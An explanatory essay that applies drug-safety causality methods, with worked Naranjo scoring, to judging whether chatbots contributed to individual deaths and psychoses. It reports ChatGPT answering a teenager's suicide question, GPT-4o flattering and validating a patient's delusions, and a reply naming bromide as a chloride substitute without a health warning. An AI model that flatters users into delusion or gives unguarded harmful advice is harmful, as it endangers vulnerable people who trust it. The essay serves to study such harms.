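# Judging whether an AI system contributed to one person's harm: what drug-safety causality assessment offers

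## What it means to say an AI system contributed to one person's harm

Causality assessment means judging whether a particular exposure, such as a medicine, contributed to a particular person's harm. Drug-safety assessors have done this for decades. The same judgment is now needed for AI, because people have died, fallen ill or suffered losses after using an AI system, or after someone else used one on them.

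One such case is in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public database that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles from news coverage. The entry, *Teenager Dies by Suicide After ChatGPT Provides Harmful Advice*, concerns Luca Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire in England, who died in May 2025 after using OpenAI's chatbot. A short note below the summary, labelled "AI generated", classifies the death as an AI incident on the grounds that it "directly followed the use of the AI system, establishing a causal link".

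The inquest, a public fact-finding hearing into a death, covered much more. It concluded in Winchester in March 2026. Particle.news' *Inquest Says Teen Bypassed ChatGPT Safeguards Before Suicide*, a machine-written digest and so a weak source, reports that police told the court Luca had asked ChatGPT about suicide at around 12:30 a.m. before his death, and that it had answered. Police had also found 14 farewell messages on his phone. His parents had not known he was struggling. Friends said he had told them about a "bully or be bullied" culture at his former school, and the coroner, Christopher Wilkinson, noted that the earlier death of another student had affected Luca. Wilkinson recorded a conclusion of suicide and voiced concern about the influence of chatbots, but the digest mentions no finding that ChatGPT caused or contributed to the death.

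The note's one other premise is that Luca obtained harmful information from the chatbot. This describes the exposure, which is what the AI system did that reached the person (which version, which outputs, when and how much). The step from exposure to cause rests only on the order of events.

The order of events is equally consistent with any earlier event being a cause, including the culture at the school and the loss of the other student. *If you're not a bully, you're a bully* (2026), by the anti-bullying group Bullying Without Borders, instead attributes the suicide to cyberbullying, although the inquest evidence it recounts mostly concerns behaviour at a school. This inference is no better than the note's. Both could be right, since a death can have several causes, but neither source gives a reason to think so.

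The monitor's design makes sentences like the one about Luca Walker likely. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models from OpenAI sort news events into AI incidents, AI hazards and unrelated events, and another model writes the title and summary from three news articles. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and a hazard is an event that could plausibly do so. No class covers harm that followed AI use but whose cause is still undetermined. A model sorting a story about a death and a chatbot must therefore label it an incident, which implies causation, or label it a hazard, as if the harm had not yet happened, or unrelated to AI. The OECD warns that it does not independently verify the information, and it asks readers not to report it as the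 organisation's official view.

Other entries have similar wording. The OECD's *California Teen Dies After ChatGPT Provides Drug Advice* (2026) says the chatbot's advice "directly contributed" to an 18-year-old's fatal overdose. The OECD's *Fatal Police Shooting After AI-Driven Psychosis Involving ChatGPT* (2025) uses the phrase "a direct link", and the man who died, Alex Taylor, already had schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Those diagnoses do not rule out a contribution, but they raise the question of how he would have fared without the chatbot, and calling the link "direct" leaves that question unanswered.

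A case from Bolton shows the weakness more plainly. Charlotte Leader, aged 23, sent her last recorded messages to ChatGPT in July 2024, asking for help. Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death* reports that the pathologist could not determine why she died and that the inquest ended with an open conclusion. Her death, too, followed her use of ChatGPT, but nobody could responsibly call that a causal link when the cause of death is unknown.

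Chatbots are also so common that a good deal of harm will follow their use by coincidence. A 2026 survey by the American research organisation Pew, cited in the *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), found that around 50% of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use them. If chatbots had no effect on anyone, and teenagers who came to harm were just as likely to use them as other teenagers, about 64 in every 100 harmed teenagers would still be users. In many of those cases, a reporter could truthfully write that the harm came after the use.

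Luca Walker's case is stronger than that. The conversation was about suicide and took place shortly before he died, which is real evidence that it contributed. But the subject and timing would also match if he had already decided to kill himself and then went looking for information. It would help to know whether he wrote the farewell messages before or after the conversation, though the answers could still have made a difference even if he had already decided.

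The coroner's conclusion does not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT either, because a coroner can give a bare conclusion of suicide whether or not something else contributed to the death. Some coroners do name the cause in the conclusion. In the case of Molly Russell, a teenager who had viewed harmful material on social media, the coroner concluded that she died "while suffering depression and the negative effects of online content", as the Molly Rose Foundation's *Molly's Inquest* records. Other coroners keep such findings out of the conclusion. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Leo Barber Prevention of future deaths report* (2025), on another 16-year-old, gives the conclusion only as "Suicide". Yet the same coroner found that pro-suicide material online had contributed to the boy's actions, according to *Inquest into self-inflicted death of 16-year-old Leo Barber finds missed opportunity*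 by Garden Court North, the barristers' chambers that represented his family.

### Causation in general and in one person

The note about Luca Walker has no comparison between what happened and what would have happened to the boy that night without the chatbot's answers. No one can observe this second outcome, called the counterfactual, so an assessor (the person, panel or program that judges the case) has to infer it from whatever is in the records.

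General causation is whether a kind of exposure can cause a kind of harm, such as whether weeks of agreeable chatbot conversation can bring on delusions. Individual causation is whether the exposure did cause or worsen the harm in one person, such as whether those conversations brought on a particular woman's delusions. If an exposure is known not to cause a harm, it can be ruled out in the individual case. If it can cause the harm, it still may not have done so in that person. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, but some smokers with lung cancer would have developed it anyway. With AI, the answer to the general question is often unknown, so a judgment about one person has to rely more on the details of that case than it would for a medicine whose side effects doctors already know.

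An AI system contributed to a person's harm if, without the system's part, the harm would not have happened, or would have come later or been milder. Other causes may also have been needed. Inquests already make findings of this kind about other products. In March 2026, a London coroner found that Arthur Soames's gambling disorder had contributed to his death by worsening the distress that anxiety and depression caused him (Leigh Day, *Inquest into death of Arthur Soames finds gambling disorder*, 2026). Timing matters most for deaths, because everyone dies eventually and claiming that a death would have happened anyway means little without saying when.

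A confounder is a factor that makes both the AI use and the harm more likely, so that the two occur together without one causing the other. Untreated mental illness is an example. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), the charity Samaritans describes people in the UK turning to chatbots for support, often because of long delays in National Health Service (NHS) treatment. The illness they are waiting to have treated also raises their risk of self-harm, and would do so even if chatbots did not exist.

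An alternative cause is something other than the AI system that could by itself explain the person's harm. Stimulant medication can set off psychosis in someone who has never used a chatbot. An alternative cause is part of one person's history, unlike a confounder, which distorts comparisons between groups of people. The same fact can be both. For example, someone who has not slept for days has more time to use a chatbot and is also more likely to become psychotic.

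### Contribution, fault, defect and liability

Finding that an AI system contributed to someone's harm does not by itself establish fault, a product defect or legal liability. A drug can kill a patient who has an allergy nobody could have known about, even if the manufacturer made it properly and the doctor prescribed it correctly. Fault means that a person or company behaved worse than they should have. A product defect is a flaw in the product itself, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. Legal liability means that the law holds someone responsible for the harm, and the rules differ between countries.

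The OECD's definition of an incident keeps to this separation. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, list "use" beside "malfunction", and they count uses outside the system's intended purpose, including deliberate misuse. A system that works as its maker intended can therefore be part of an incident. The definition does require that the system led to the harm, which is assumed in the Walker note.

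Failings can also occur without contributing to harm, as when a chatbot writes an appalling reply that the user never reads. 5 Essex Chambers' *Inquest into the death of Leonard Farruku concludes* reports that the coroner identified missed opportunities by the Home Office and an NHS trust but found that they had not caused the death. Leigh Day's *Teenager Frankie Thomas took her own life after reading graphic content online* (2021) reports that the coroner found that the school's failure to keep the 15-year-old from harmful websites had "more than minimally" contributed to her death. Both coroners found institutional failings, but they reached different conclusions about whether better performance would have changed the outcome, which requires separate evidence.

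Lawsuits tend to combine questions of design, causation and legal responsibility. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covers a mother's lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. To win such a claim, she would ordinarily have to show that the design was flawed, that it contributed to the death, and that the law holds the company responsible. A court could find that the design was flawed but didn't contribute to the death, or that the conversations contributed but the product wasn't flawed.

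### Three ways a chatbot and a psychosis can go together

Psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, shows how much a judgment about contribution depends on the choice of counterfactual. Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) treated a woman with no history of psychosis who had gone several days without sleep while using a chatbot heavily. She had become convinced that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. In *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, López González reports the case and describes three possible relationships between chatbot and illness set out by Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists.

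The woman's heavy chatbot use may have been a symptom of her illness. Sarma has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic, but the showers do not cause the mania. Without them, it would start on the same day and be just as severe. If the woman's chatbot use was similar, the chatbot contributed nothing to her illness, because without it she would have had an equally severe psychosis at the same time, perhaps with different delusions.

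Using the chatbot may instead have triggered an illness that the woman would otherwise not have had, as lack of sleep and some drugs can do. In that case, the whole episode counts as harm to which the chatbot contributed.

The use may instead have hastened or worsened an illness that was coming anyway. In Sarma's words, such people "got sick faster" or "got more sick". Without the chatbot, this woman would still have become psychotic, but later or less severely. The chatbot still contributed to her harm, but its share is smaller because it includes only the time she lost or the added severity.

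All three women would look much the same on the ward. One person can also fit more than one description, since early mania might keep someone up all night with a chatbot whose replies then feed the delusion. This chatbot warned the woman that a full download of her brother's consciousness was impossible, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". Other factors may also have contributed, as she was short of sleep, took prescribed stimulants and was prone to magical thinking. The UCSF group calls the condition "AI-associated psychosis" because, Sarma says, they do not know what the relationship is.

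### Why drug safety is a natural model

Drug safety assessment starts from equally poor evidence. A doctor or a patient reports that a rash, a seizure or a death came after a medicine. The report covers one person, with no control group, and that person was often taking other medicines as well. Confounding is inherent, since people take drugs because they are ill, much as some people open a chatbot because they are in distress. Assessors could not dismiss such reports, which may be the first sign of a real danger, or take them at face value. They settled on fixed questions about timing, other causes, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug or took it again, and graded the answers on scales from unlikely to certain.

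The parallel with drugs is imperfect because every tablet in a packet is meant to be the same, whereas a chatbot's replies vary between users and versions. Unlike a tablet, a chatbot can also leave a transcript. It is not yet clear how far an assessor with one harmed person's records can judge whether an AI system contributed, how confident that judgement can be, and which drug-safety questions are still useful when the exposure is a conversation or an automated decision.

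## How drug-safety assessors grade a single case

Drug-safety assessors have never settled on one method. A 2008 systematic review found 34 methods and sorted them into three families, according to Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017) in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*. In the first, an expert reads the whole case and compares it with written criteria to choose a verdict. In the second, the assessor answers fixed questions, which lead to a verdict through a points total or a branching chart. In the third, the assessor calculates a probability. The verdict, called a causality category, is usually a word such as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely".

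Most methods use the same few facts: the timing, other possible causes, whether doctors already know of the reaction, whether the harm subsides when the patient stops the drug (dechallenge), and whether it returns if the patient resumes it (rechallenge). According to Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, the methods differ mainly in how they use these facts, and expert judgement is the most common approach because the other two families of methods have proved hard to apply reliably.

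### Expert judgement against written criteria

The best-known method of this kind is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which work together on international drug monitoring. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) sets out the system's six categories. A case should reasonably meet every criterion of the category it is placed in.

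| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Certain | The timing is plausible. Disease or other drugs cannot explain the event. The response to withdrawal is plausible. The event is a specific, objective disorder or a recognised drug effect. Rechallenge, if necessary, is satisfactory. |
| Probable or likely | The timing is reasonable. Disease or other drugs are unlikely to be the cause. The response to withdrawal is clinically reasonable. Rechallenge is not necessary. |
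| Possible | The timing is reasonable. Disease or other drugs could also explain the event. Information on withdrawal may be missing or unclear. |
| Unlikely | The timing makes a link improbable, though not impossible. Disease or other drugs offer a plausible explanation. |
| Conditional or unclassified | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are still examining additional data. |
| Unassessable or unclassifiable | The information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it. |

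The first four categories grade the link between drug and event, and the other two describe the state of the records. Assessors use "conditional" temporarily for a case they cannot judge yet, perhaps because a test result is still to come. They use "unassessable" for a case that nobody will ever be able to judge. Charlotte Leader's death in Bolton would probably be classed as unassessable, since the pathologist could not determine why she died.

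Even when the timing is identical, assessors can distinguish a probable case from a possible one by whether something else could explain the event and by what happened after the patient stopped the drug.

The criteria leave a lot to the assessor's judgment. They don't specify how many days make a "reasonable" delay, and Mouton and colleagues call the guidance "intentionally non-explicit", so two assessors can read the same words differently. The looseness also makes the system easy to adapt. In *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, reviewers used the WHO-UMC categories for a procedure that involves no drug. For local reactions, they mainly considered how the reaction related to the treatment site, and they considered withdrawal only where it applied. Zaki also notes that previous knowledge of a reaction plays a smaller part in this system, so an assessor can grade a reaction that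 no one has reported before.

### Ten questions and a total

In *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981), Naranjo, Busto and colleagues wanted a method that depended less on how each assessor read a definition. They gave two doctors and four pharmacists 63 published cases, and the six often disagreed when they had only verbal definitions. The team replaced the definitions with a set of ten questions, on each of which "don't know" scores 0.

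| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do previous conclusive reports of this reaction exist? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient received the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received a specific antagonist? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient received the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Are there alternative causes that could on their own have produced it? | −1 | +2 |
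| 6. Did it reappear when the patient received a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find the drug in blood or other fluids at a toxic concentration? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was it more severe at a higher dose, or less severe at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had this drug, or one like it, affected the patient in a similar way before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the reaction definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Totals can range from −4 to 13, according to LiverTox, a US National Institutes of Health reference work on drug-induced liver injury that also gives instructions for each question.

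A case needs few points to be graded "possible". If the event came after the drug and the answer to every other question is "don't know", the total is 2, which is enough. In its note on Luca Walker, the OECD found "a causal link" from an order of events that would earn only those 2 points.

A "definite" rating is much harder to reach. A patient who has never had the drug before and has no rechallenge, placebo test or toxic blood level can score at most 8, which is too low, even if every other answer points to the drug.

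On six of the ten questions, "no" scores the same as "don't know". One of the six is dechallenge, which asks whether the patient improved after stopping the drug. A patient who stopped and did not improve therefore gets the same score on that question as one who never stopped. If the harm should have subsided after stopping, this scoring ignores evidence against the drug.

Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, point out that nobody has justified the Naranjo scale's weights or cut-offs, in the original paper or since. Other scoring methods use different cut-offs. *Lymphocyte transformation test in pediatric drug hypersensitivity* explains that the Spanish drug-safety system uses seven criteria and a scale from −8 to +11, with "probable" at 6 or 7 and "definite" from 8. Naranjo and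 colleagues themselves saw no empirical evidence that reactions fall into four separate classes, and they preferred to use the actual score.

### One rash, scored from start to finish

A teaching case in the University of Calgary's *Causality Assessment Tools, Part 2* shows how the questions work. A 70-year-old woman has septic arthritis, an infection in a joint. Her doctors start her on two antibiotics, vancomycin and piperacillin/tazobactam, and switch her to a third, cefazolin, once the laboratory identifies the bacterium. About ten days after starting antibiotics, she develops a measles-like rash. Her count of eosinophils, white blood cells that often increase in allergic reactions, is slowly rising. She needs four weeks of treatment in all and is still taking cefazolin, so her doctors have to decide whether to stop it.

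The case description ends at the bedside. The discussion below assumes that the rash began after the switch to cefazolin and uses hypothetical results for stopping and restarting the drug.

Cefazolin gets 1 point because doctors already know it can cause rashes, and 2 because the rash came after it. It gets 1 more for objective evidence, since staff saw the rash, and LiverTox gives a rash in the medical notes as an example of such evidence. It loses 1 because either of the earlier antibiotics could have caused the rash on its own. The other answers are all "don't know". The total is 3, which is "possible".

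Naranjo and colleagues recommend scoring each suspected drug separately and treating the one with the highest score as the most likely cause. That doesn't help here, because all three drugs score 3. Vancomycin and piperacillin/tazobactam can also cause rashes, the patient also took them before the rash appeared, and for each of them the other two drugs are possible alternative causes.

Suppose the doctors replace cefazolin with an unrelated antibiotic, and the rash fades within a week. This dechallenge adds 1 point, bringing the total to 4, which is still "possible". The caution is reasonable, because the rash might have faded anyway. If vancomycin had caused it, it might already have been fading before she stopped cefazolin. LiverTox's instructions accept an improvement "at any time after stopping the medication", so an assessor who took them literally would also give the point to the two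 earlier drugs. If the doctors had also treated the rash with a general remedy such as a steroid cream, and the assessor attributed the improvement to the cream, cefazolin would not get the point, because a treatment counts only if it is a specific antagonist.

Now suppose a surgeon gives her cefazolin alone some months later, and the rash comes back. This rechallenge raises the total by 2 points to 6, or "probable". It also weakens the other explanations, because she took neither of the other antibiotics this time. If the assessor decides there is no alternative cause, the score for question 5 goes from −1 to +2, and the total rises to 9.

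| Question | At the bedside | After stopping | After restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Previous reports | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Timing | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Dechallenge | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Rechallenge | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| 5. Alternative causes | −1 | −1 | −1 or +2 |
| 6 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Objective evidence | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total for cefazolin | 3 | 4 | 6 or 9 |
| Category | Possible | Possible | Probable or definite |

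The woman's doctors have seen her on cefazolin, off it, and on it again, which is about as close as anyone can come to observing what would have happened to her without the drug. Two rashes that came and went with the drug are harder to explain as coincidence than one. Strictly, the second rash shows only that cefazolin can give her a rash, but it is reasonable to infer that the drug also caused the first.

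If the rash had not come back, her score would have dropped by 1 point, back to 3, where it was on the day her doctors first saw the rash. The verdict would again have been "possible", even though the doctors would now have had direct evidence against cefazolin as the cause.

Doctors often cannot try a rechallenge, because the second reaction might be worse than the first. According to LiverTox, assessors using the Naranjo scale can still answer "yes" to question 4 if the causal association is well known and a rechallenge is ruled out for clinical or ethical reasons. In this case, that rule could raise cefazolin's score from 4 to 6 after the dechallenge without any new information about the patient. It also counts earlier knowledge twice, in questions 1 and 4.

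Some reactions start when a patient stops a drug. For these, Naranjo and colleagues reverse the two tests, so restarting the drug replaces dechallenge and stopping it again replaces rechallenge.

Under the WHO-UMC criteria, the case would also start at "possible". After the dechallenge, it could move to "probable" if the assessor thought the two earlier antibiotics were unlikely to be responsible. A positive rechallenge could make it "certain" if the assessor considered a measles-like rash specific enough.

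### A decision tree instead of points

Gallagher and colleagues had difficulty using the Naranjo scale when they studied children with suspected drug reactions in Liverpool. Several questions didn't suit their cases, so they often answered "unknown", which kept the scores low. Some children repeatedly developed a fever and a shortage of white blood cells during chemotherapy. The investigators all considered these reactions definite, but the scores were too low for the scale's "definite" category.

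The Liverpool causality tool turns the ten questions of the Naranjo scale into a flowchart. It drops the placebo question, because doctors hardly ever give placebos outside trials, and combines the question about rechallenge (giving the drug again) with the one about higher doses. A previous reaction to the same drug in the same patient, which scores 1 point on the Naranjo scale, carries the same weight as a positive rechallenge. The tool also adds a question about lasting damage, since a permanent injury will not improve when the patient stops the drug.

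The question on alternative causes changed most. Gallagher and colleagues thought the Naranjo wording made it difficult to answer "no", presumably because an assessor can nearly always think of something else that might have caused the event. With the Liverpool tool, assessors judge how likely the other cause is, and they can answer "unsure".

Each answer leads the assessor to another question or to a verdict, with no score to add up. Gallagher and colleagues argue that weights tend to work only in settings like the one where they were tested, whereas a sound yes-or-no question should work more widely. The assessor can reach "definite" only if the patient has had a positive rechallenge or had the same reaction to the same drug before.

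Seven assessors judged the same 40 children's cases with both tools, which gave 280 verdicts for each. The Naranjo scale produced 8 "definite" verdicts and the Liverpool tool 125. Many of the children had had repeated courses of chemotherapy, so an earlier reaction was often on record. The designers had also adjusted the Liverpool tool until its verdicts looked right to them, changing its branches after an early version produced 85% "definite" verdicts, which they considered too many. When Mouton and colleagues tried the finished tool on adults in South African hospitals, 3 of 96 verdicts were "definite", compared with 8 of 96 under WHO-UMC. The word "definite" therefore means little unless the assessor names the method.

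Branches can also lose information. An assessor who is unsure whether an underlying disease caused the event never reaches the question about rechallenge, so even a positive rechallenge has no effect on the verdict. In the South African study, about half of the assessments that got past the first question never reached the questions on rechallenge and past reactions.

Those assessors also reported not knowing how to proceed when the patient had died, when nobody had stopped the drug, or when a second drug was under suspicion. The last two problems apply to the woman with the rash, because at the bedside she is still taking cefazolin and two other drugs are also suspected. The first applies to many of the AI cases that reach an inquest.

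### Separate scores and a check for coincidence

French assessors score separately some of the facts that the Naranjo scale adds together. Their method dates from 1978 and was updated in 1985 and 2011, according to *Causality assessment in pharmacovigilance* (2016). *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) lists seven criteria in two groups. Three are chronological and cover dechallenge, rechallenge and the timing of the drug. Four are semiological, meaning that they concern signs and symptoms and their possible causes: whether the clinical picture suggests the drug, whether the patient had factors that favour the reaction, whether something other than a drug could explain it, and what specific laboratory tests show. The French medicines agency's similar method for cosmetics, described in *Imputabilité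 des effets indésirables liés aux produits cosmétiques* (ANSM, 2013), has six criteria and also scores chronology and symptoms separately.

With separate scores for timing and symptoms, an assessor can see how much each supports the verdict. After a positive rechallenge, the evidence from timing would be strong in the woman's case, but her symptoms would be less convincing because infections can also cause measles-like rashes. A patient with weaker timing and a more distinctive illness could also have a Naranjo total of 6.

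*Updating the French method for the causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (2013) describes a revision that increased the intrinsic score, which covers the case itself, from five levels to seven. A separate scale covers published knowledge of the reaction and distinguishes expected reactions from unexpected ones. Because the two are scored separately, the first report of a reaction can score well on its own facts, and a well-known side effect doesn't make a weak case look stronger. The revision also added an informativeness scale. This is close to an evidence grade, because it rates the quality of a case's records separately from how strong the causal link looks.

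The WHO has a different procedure for vaccines. Its manual, *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)*, is for the national committees and programme staff who review serious events after vaccination. These reviewers constantly have to consider coincidence, because a vaccination campaign may reach nearly every child in a country, and some of those children would have fallen ill the following week anyway. They can't use dechallenge, because a single injection can't be undone.

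The procedure has four steps, and the assessor looks for other causes from the start. Even if the timing fits and the vaccine could biologically have caused the event, the assessor has to look for evidence that it did not. If another cause convincingly explains the event, the assessor classifies it as coincidental.

This order keeps assessors from blaming a vaccine for every illness that follows it, but it can also lead them to rule out the vaccine too quickly. A child with a condition that makes seizures more likely might not have had one that week without the fever that followed the injection. The vaccine would then have contributed, even though the condition was also necessary. LiverTox's instructions for the Naranjo scale guard against this mistake by stating that a risk factor is not an alternative cause.

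Knowing how often an event happens without the exposure helps an assessor judge whether it was a coincidence. Probabilistic methods use these rates directly. Manjhi and colleagues describe one such method, the Bayesian Adverse Reaction Diagnostic Instrument, which starts with odds from population studies and adjusts them for the patient's history, the timing, and what happened after withdrawal or re-exposure. It can compare several possible causes, so it could in principle separate the three antibiotics that tied on the Naranjo scale, but the assessor would need to know how often and how soon each one causes this kind of rash. The calculations are also cumbersome, which helps explain why most assessors use the simpler methods.

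### What the methods take for granted

All of these methods were designed for medicines, vaccines or similar products, and their questions make sense only if five things are true.

The first is that the substance stays the same. Under LiverTox's instructions, a rechallenge counts only if the patient restarts the medicine at a similar dose and by the same route. This assumes that the second packet contains the same substance as the first. Similarly, an earlier report of one patient's rash is evidence about another's because both took the same molecule.

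The methods also need a measurable dose. Two of the ten Naranjo questions depend on it, one about toxic concentrations and one about raising or lowering the dose. Even with drugs, measurement doesn't always help. LiverTox notes that drug levels are rarely useful for idiosyncratic liver injury, which is unpredictable and affects only a few patients.

Third, assessors need to know the usual time course of the reaction. The Naranjo scale gives 2 points to any event that came after the drug, even a rash that appeared ten years later. The WHO-UMC criteria require a "reasonable" delay, which an assessor can judge only by knowing what delay to expect. The Roussel Uclaf Causality Assessment Method (RUCAM), which specialists use for liver injury, sets numerical thresholds. Manjhi and colleagues list 2 points for an onset between 5 and 90 days after the first dose, and 3 points if the abnormality falls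 by at least half within 8 days of stopping the drug. The harm must also be able to subside for dechallenge to be informative.

A fourth assumption is that the illness does not control the exposure. A nurse gives the woman her antibiotic on a schedule, and the rash doesn't make her take more of it. If the rash fades after the last dose, stopping the drug is a natural explanation. Stopping the showers would be a poor explanation for the recovery of the patient at UCSF who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. The showers would stop as the mania lifted, and an assessor who knew nothing else might record a positive dechallenge for showering.

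Drug-safety assessors avoid much of this problem by excluding cases in which people chose to take a harmful dose. Naranjo and colleagues excluded drug abuse and both intentional and accidental poisoning, and Mouton and colleagues excluded intentional overdoses. But chatbot users decide when to start, how long to continue and what to ask, and their state of mind can affect all three decisions. In this respect, ordinary chatbot use is more like the cases assessors exclude than the ones they grade.

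Finally, the methods rely on earlier knowledge of the reaction. In LiverTox, a "yes" to question 1 requires at least two detailed published reports or an entry in a reliable source such as a textbook. The first case of a new reaction loses only 1 point on this question, but the Naranjo definitions of "definite" and "probable" both require a "recognized response" to the drug. Without earlier cases, an assessor also has little idea how long the reaction usually takes to appear, whether it should fade after the exposure stops, or which other causes to rule out.

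## Establishing the exposure and the order of events in three published cases

A hospital chart usually records which drug a patient received, how much and when, but it has no such entry for a conversation with a chatbot. An assessor therefore has to reconstruct the exposure before judging whether it contributed to harm. Doctors managed this to different degrees in three published cases, all involving ChatGPT. In one case, they read the patient's chat logs for the case report. In another, they read the logs only months after the patient had left hospital, and in the third they never saw them.

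### Ms. A

*"You're Not Crazy"*, a case report by Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old UCSF patient who worked in medicine and believed that her dead brother had left behind a digital version of himself. She had experience with language models but had never used a chatbot. The report gives intervals instead of calendar dates.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before first use | She built up a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. |
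| After that | She started using GPT-4o, both for everyday tasks and to look for her brother. |
| The night before admission | She stayed up with the chatbot, pressing it to "unlock" information about him. |
| Several hours later | She entered a psychiatric hospital, agitated and delusional. |
| Seven days later | She went home without delusions. |
| The following weeks | She went back to ChatGPT, which upgraded her automatically to GPT-5. |
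| Three months later | She slept little because of air travel, the delusions returned, and she spent three days in hospital. |

An assessor who recorded the exposure as "ChatGPT" for both of Ms. A's episodes would miss most of what had changed between them. Before her first admission, GPT-4o had told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Before the second episode, she had named the chatbot Alfred and told it to act as a therapist, and she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues write that her second set of delusions arose "largely without encouragement" from the chatbot. In drug terms, she had taken a different tablet sold under the same brand name. Her medication had also changed between the episodes.

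### A Danish student

In 2025, a Danish man in his twenties had his first manic episode, with delusions, while finishing his master's degree. Neither he nor his family had a history of mental illness, but he was under strain at the time. He had previously used ChatGPT for everyday tasks.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| About three months before admission | He uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The reply impressed him, and he began writing to it much more. |
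| The next four weeks | He came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement with power over world events. |
| Eight weeks before admission | On a trip, his family noticed that he was elated, unusually talkative and sleeping less. |
| A few days before admission | He spent two days walking around the grounds of parliament, expecting something to happen on the stock market. |
| Day of admission | He contacted several prominent politicians, and his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department. |
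| Fifth day | He left hospital at his own request. |
| About six months after that | He read a newspaper article about chatbots and delusions and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist then read the full log. |

He had told the emergency staff on the first day that some of his ideas came from conversations with ChatGPT, but nobody followed this up. He kept using it in hospital.

The log was evidence about the illness as well as the exposure. His doctors were unsure whether he had an acute psychotic disorder or a manic episode, and they settled on mania only after reading how grandiose his messages were.

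The dates are less certain than they look in the table. If the heavy use began with the diary, three months before admission, it started about a month before the family noticed anything. But his doctors also describe eight weeks of intense use, which would mean the heavy use and the first signs began at about the same time. An assessor could find out which is right by counting the messages per day in the log.

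### A man who replaced salt with bromide

The third patient, a man of 60, also had no psychiatric history. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he had been reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. He decided to cut out the chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

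At some point he developed acne, fatigue, insomnia, slight unsteadiness and severe thirst. Then he went to an emergency department because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. He told staff that he took no medicines or supplements. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He stayed for three weeks and could tell them about the bromide and the chatbot only as he improved.

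This man had two exposures, first to ChatGPT's reply and then to bromide. Bromide can be assessed like any other drug. It has a known toxic effect, and his blood contained 1,700 mg per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. The evidence for ChatGPT's reply is his memory of it while he was recovering from psychosis. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, which is true for some purposes. Eichenberger and colleagues suspect that the reply was about something like cleaning.

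They had no access to his conversation and could only estimate from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. So they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride. Its reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This makes the man's account more believable, but it doesn't establish what he read, because they did not have his wording and he may have mentioned food.

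### What to record instead of drug, dose and time

The assessor of an AI case needs to identify the system and its version, the settings and stored information that shaped its behaviour, and its outputs. Together these correspond to the drug in a drug-safety case, and the closest equivalent of the dose is the amount of use. The assessor also needs a date for the first sign of harm, because the time of the exposure means little without it.

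| | Ms. A | Danish student | Bromide case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | GPT-4o, later GPT-5 | ChatGPT, model not reported | ChatGPT, probably 3.5 or 4.0 |
| Settings and memory | A name and a therapist's role before the second episode | 200 pages of his diary | Unknown |
| Outputs | In the logs | In the log | Known only from his memory |
| Amount of use | At least one whole night before the first admission | Eight weeks to three months of heavy use | At least one consultation |
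| First sign of harm | Within hours of the first admission, or earlier | Eight weeks before admission | Physical symptoms, undated |

Even a full model name may not identify which version a person used. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses this episode as an example of a fault in development that can lead to harm. Two people who talked to "GPT-4o" a week apart that month could have used systems that behaved quite differently. The Danish student's delusions were about American tariffs imposed in the same month, so the exact dates of his conversations matter. The published intervals in Ms. A's case are not enough to tell which version of GPT-4o she used.

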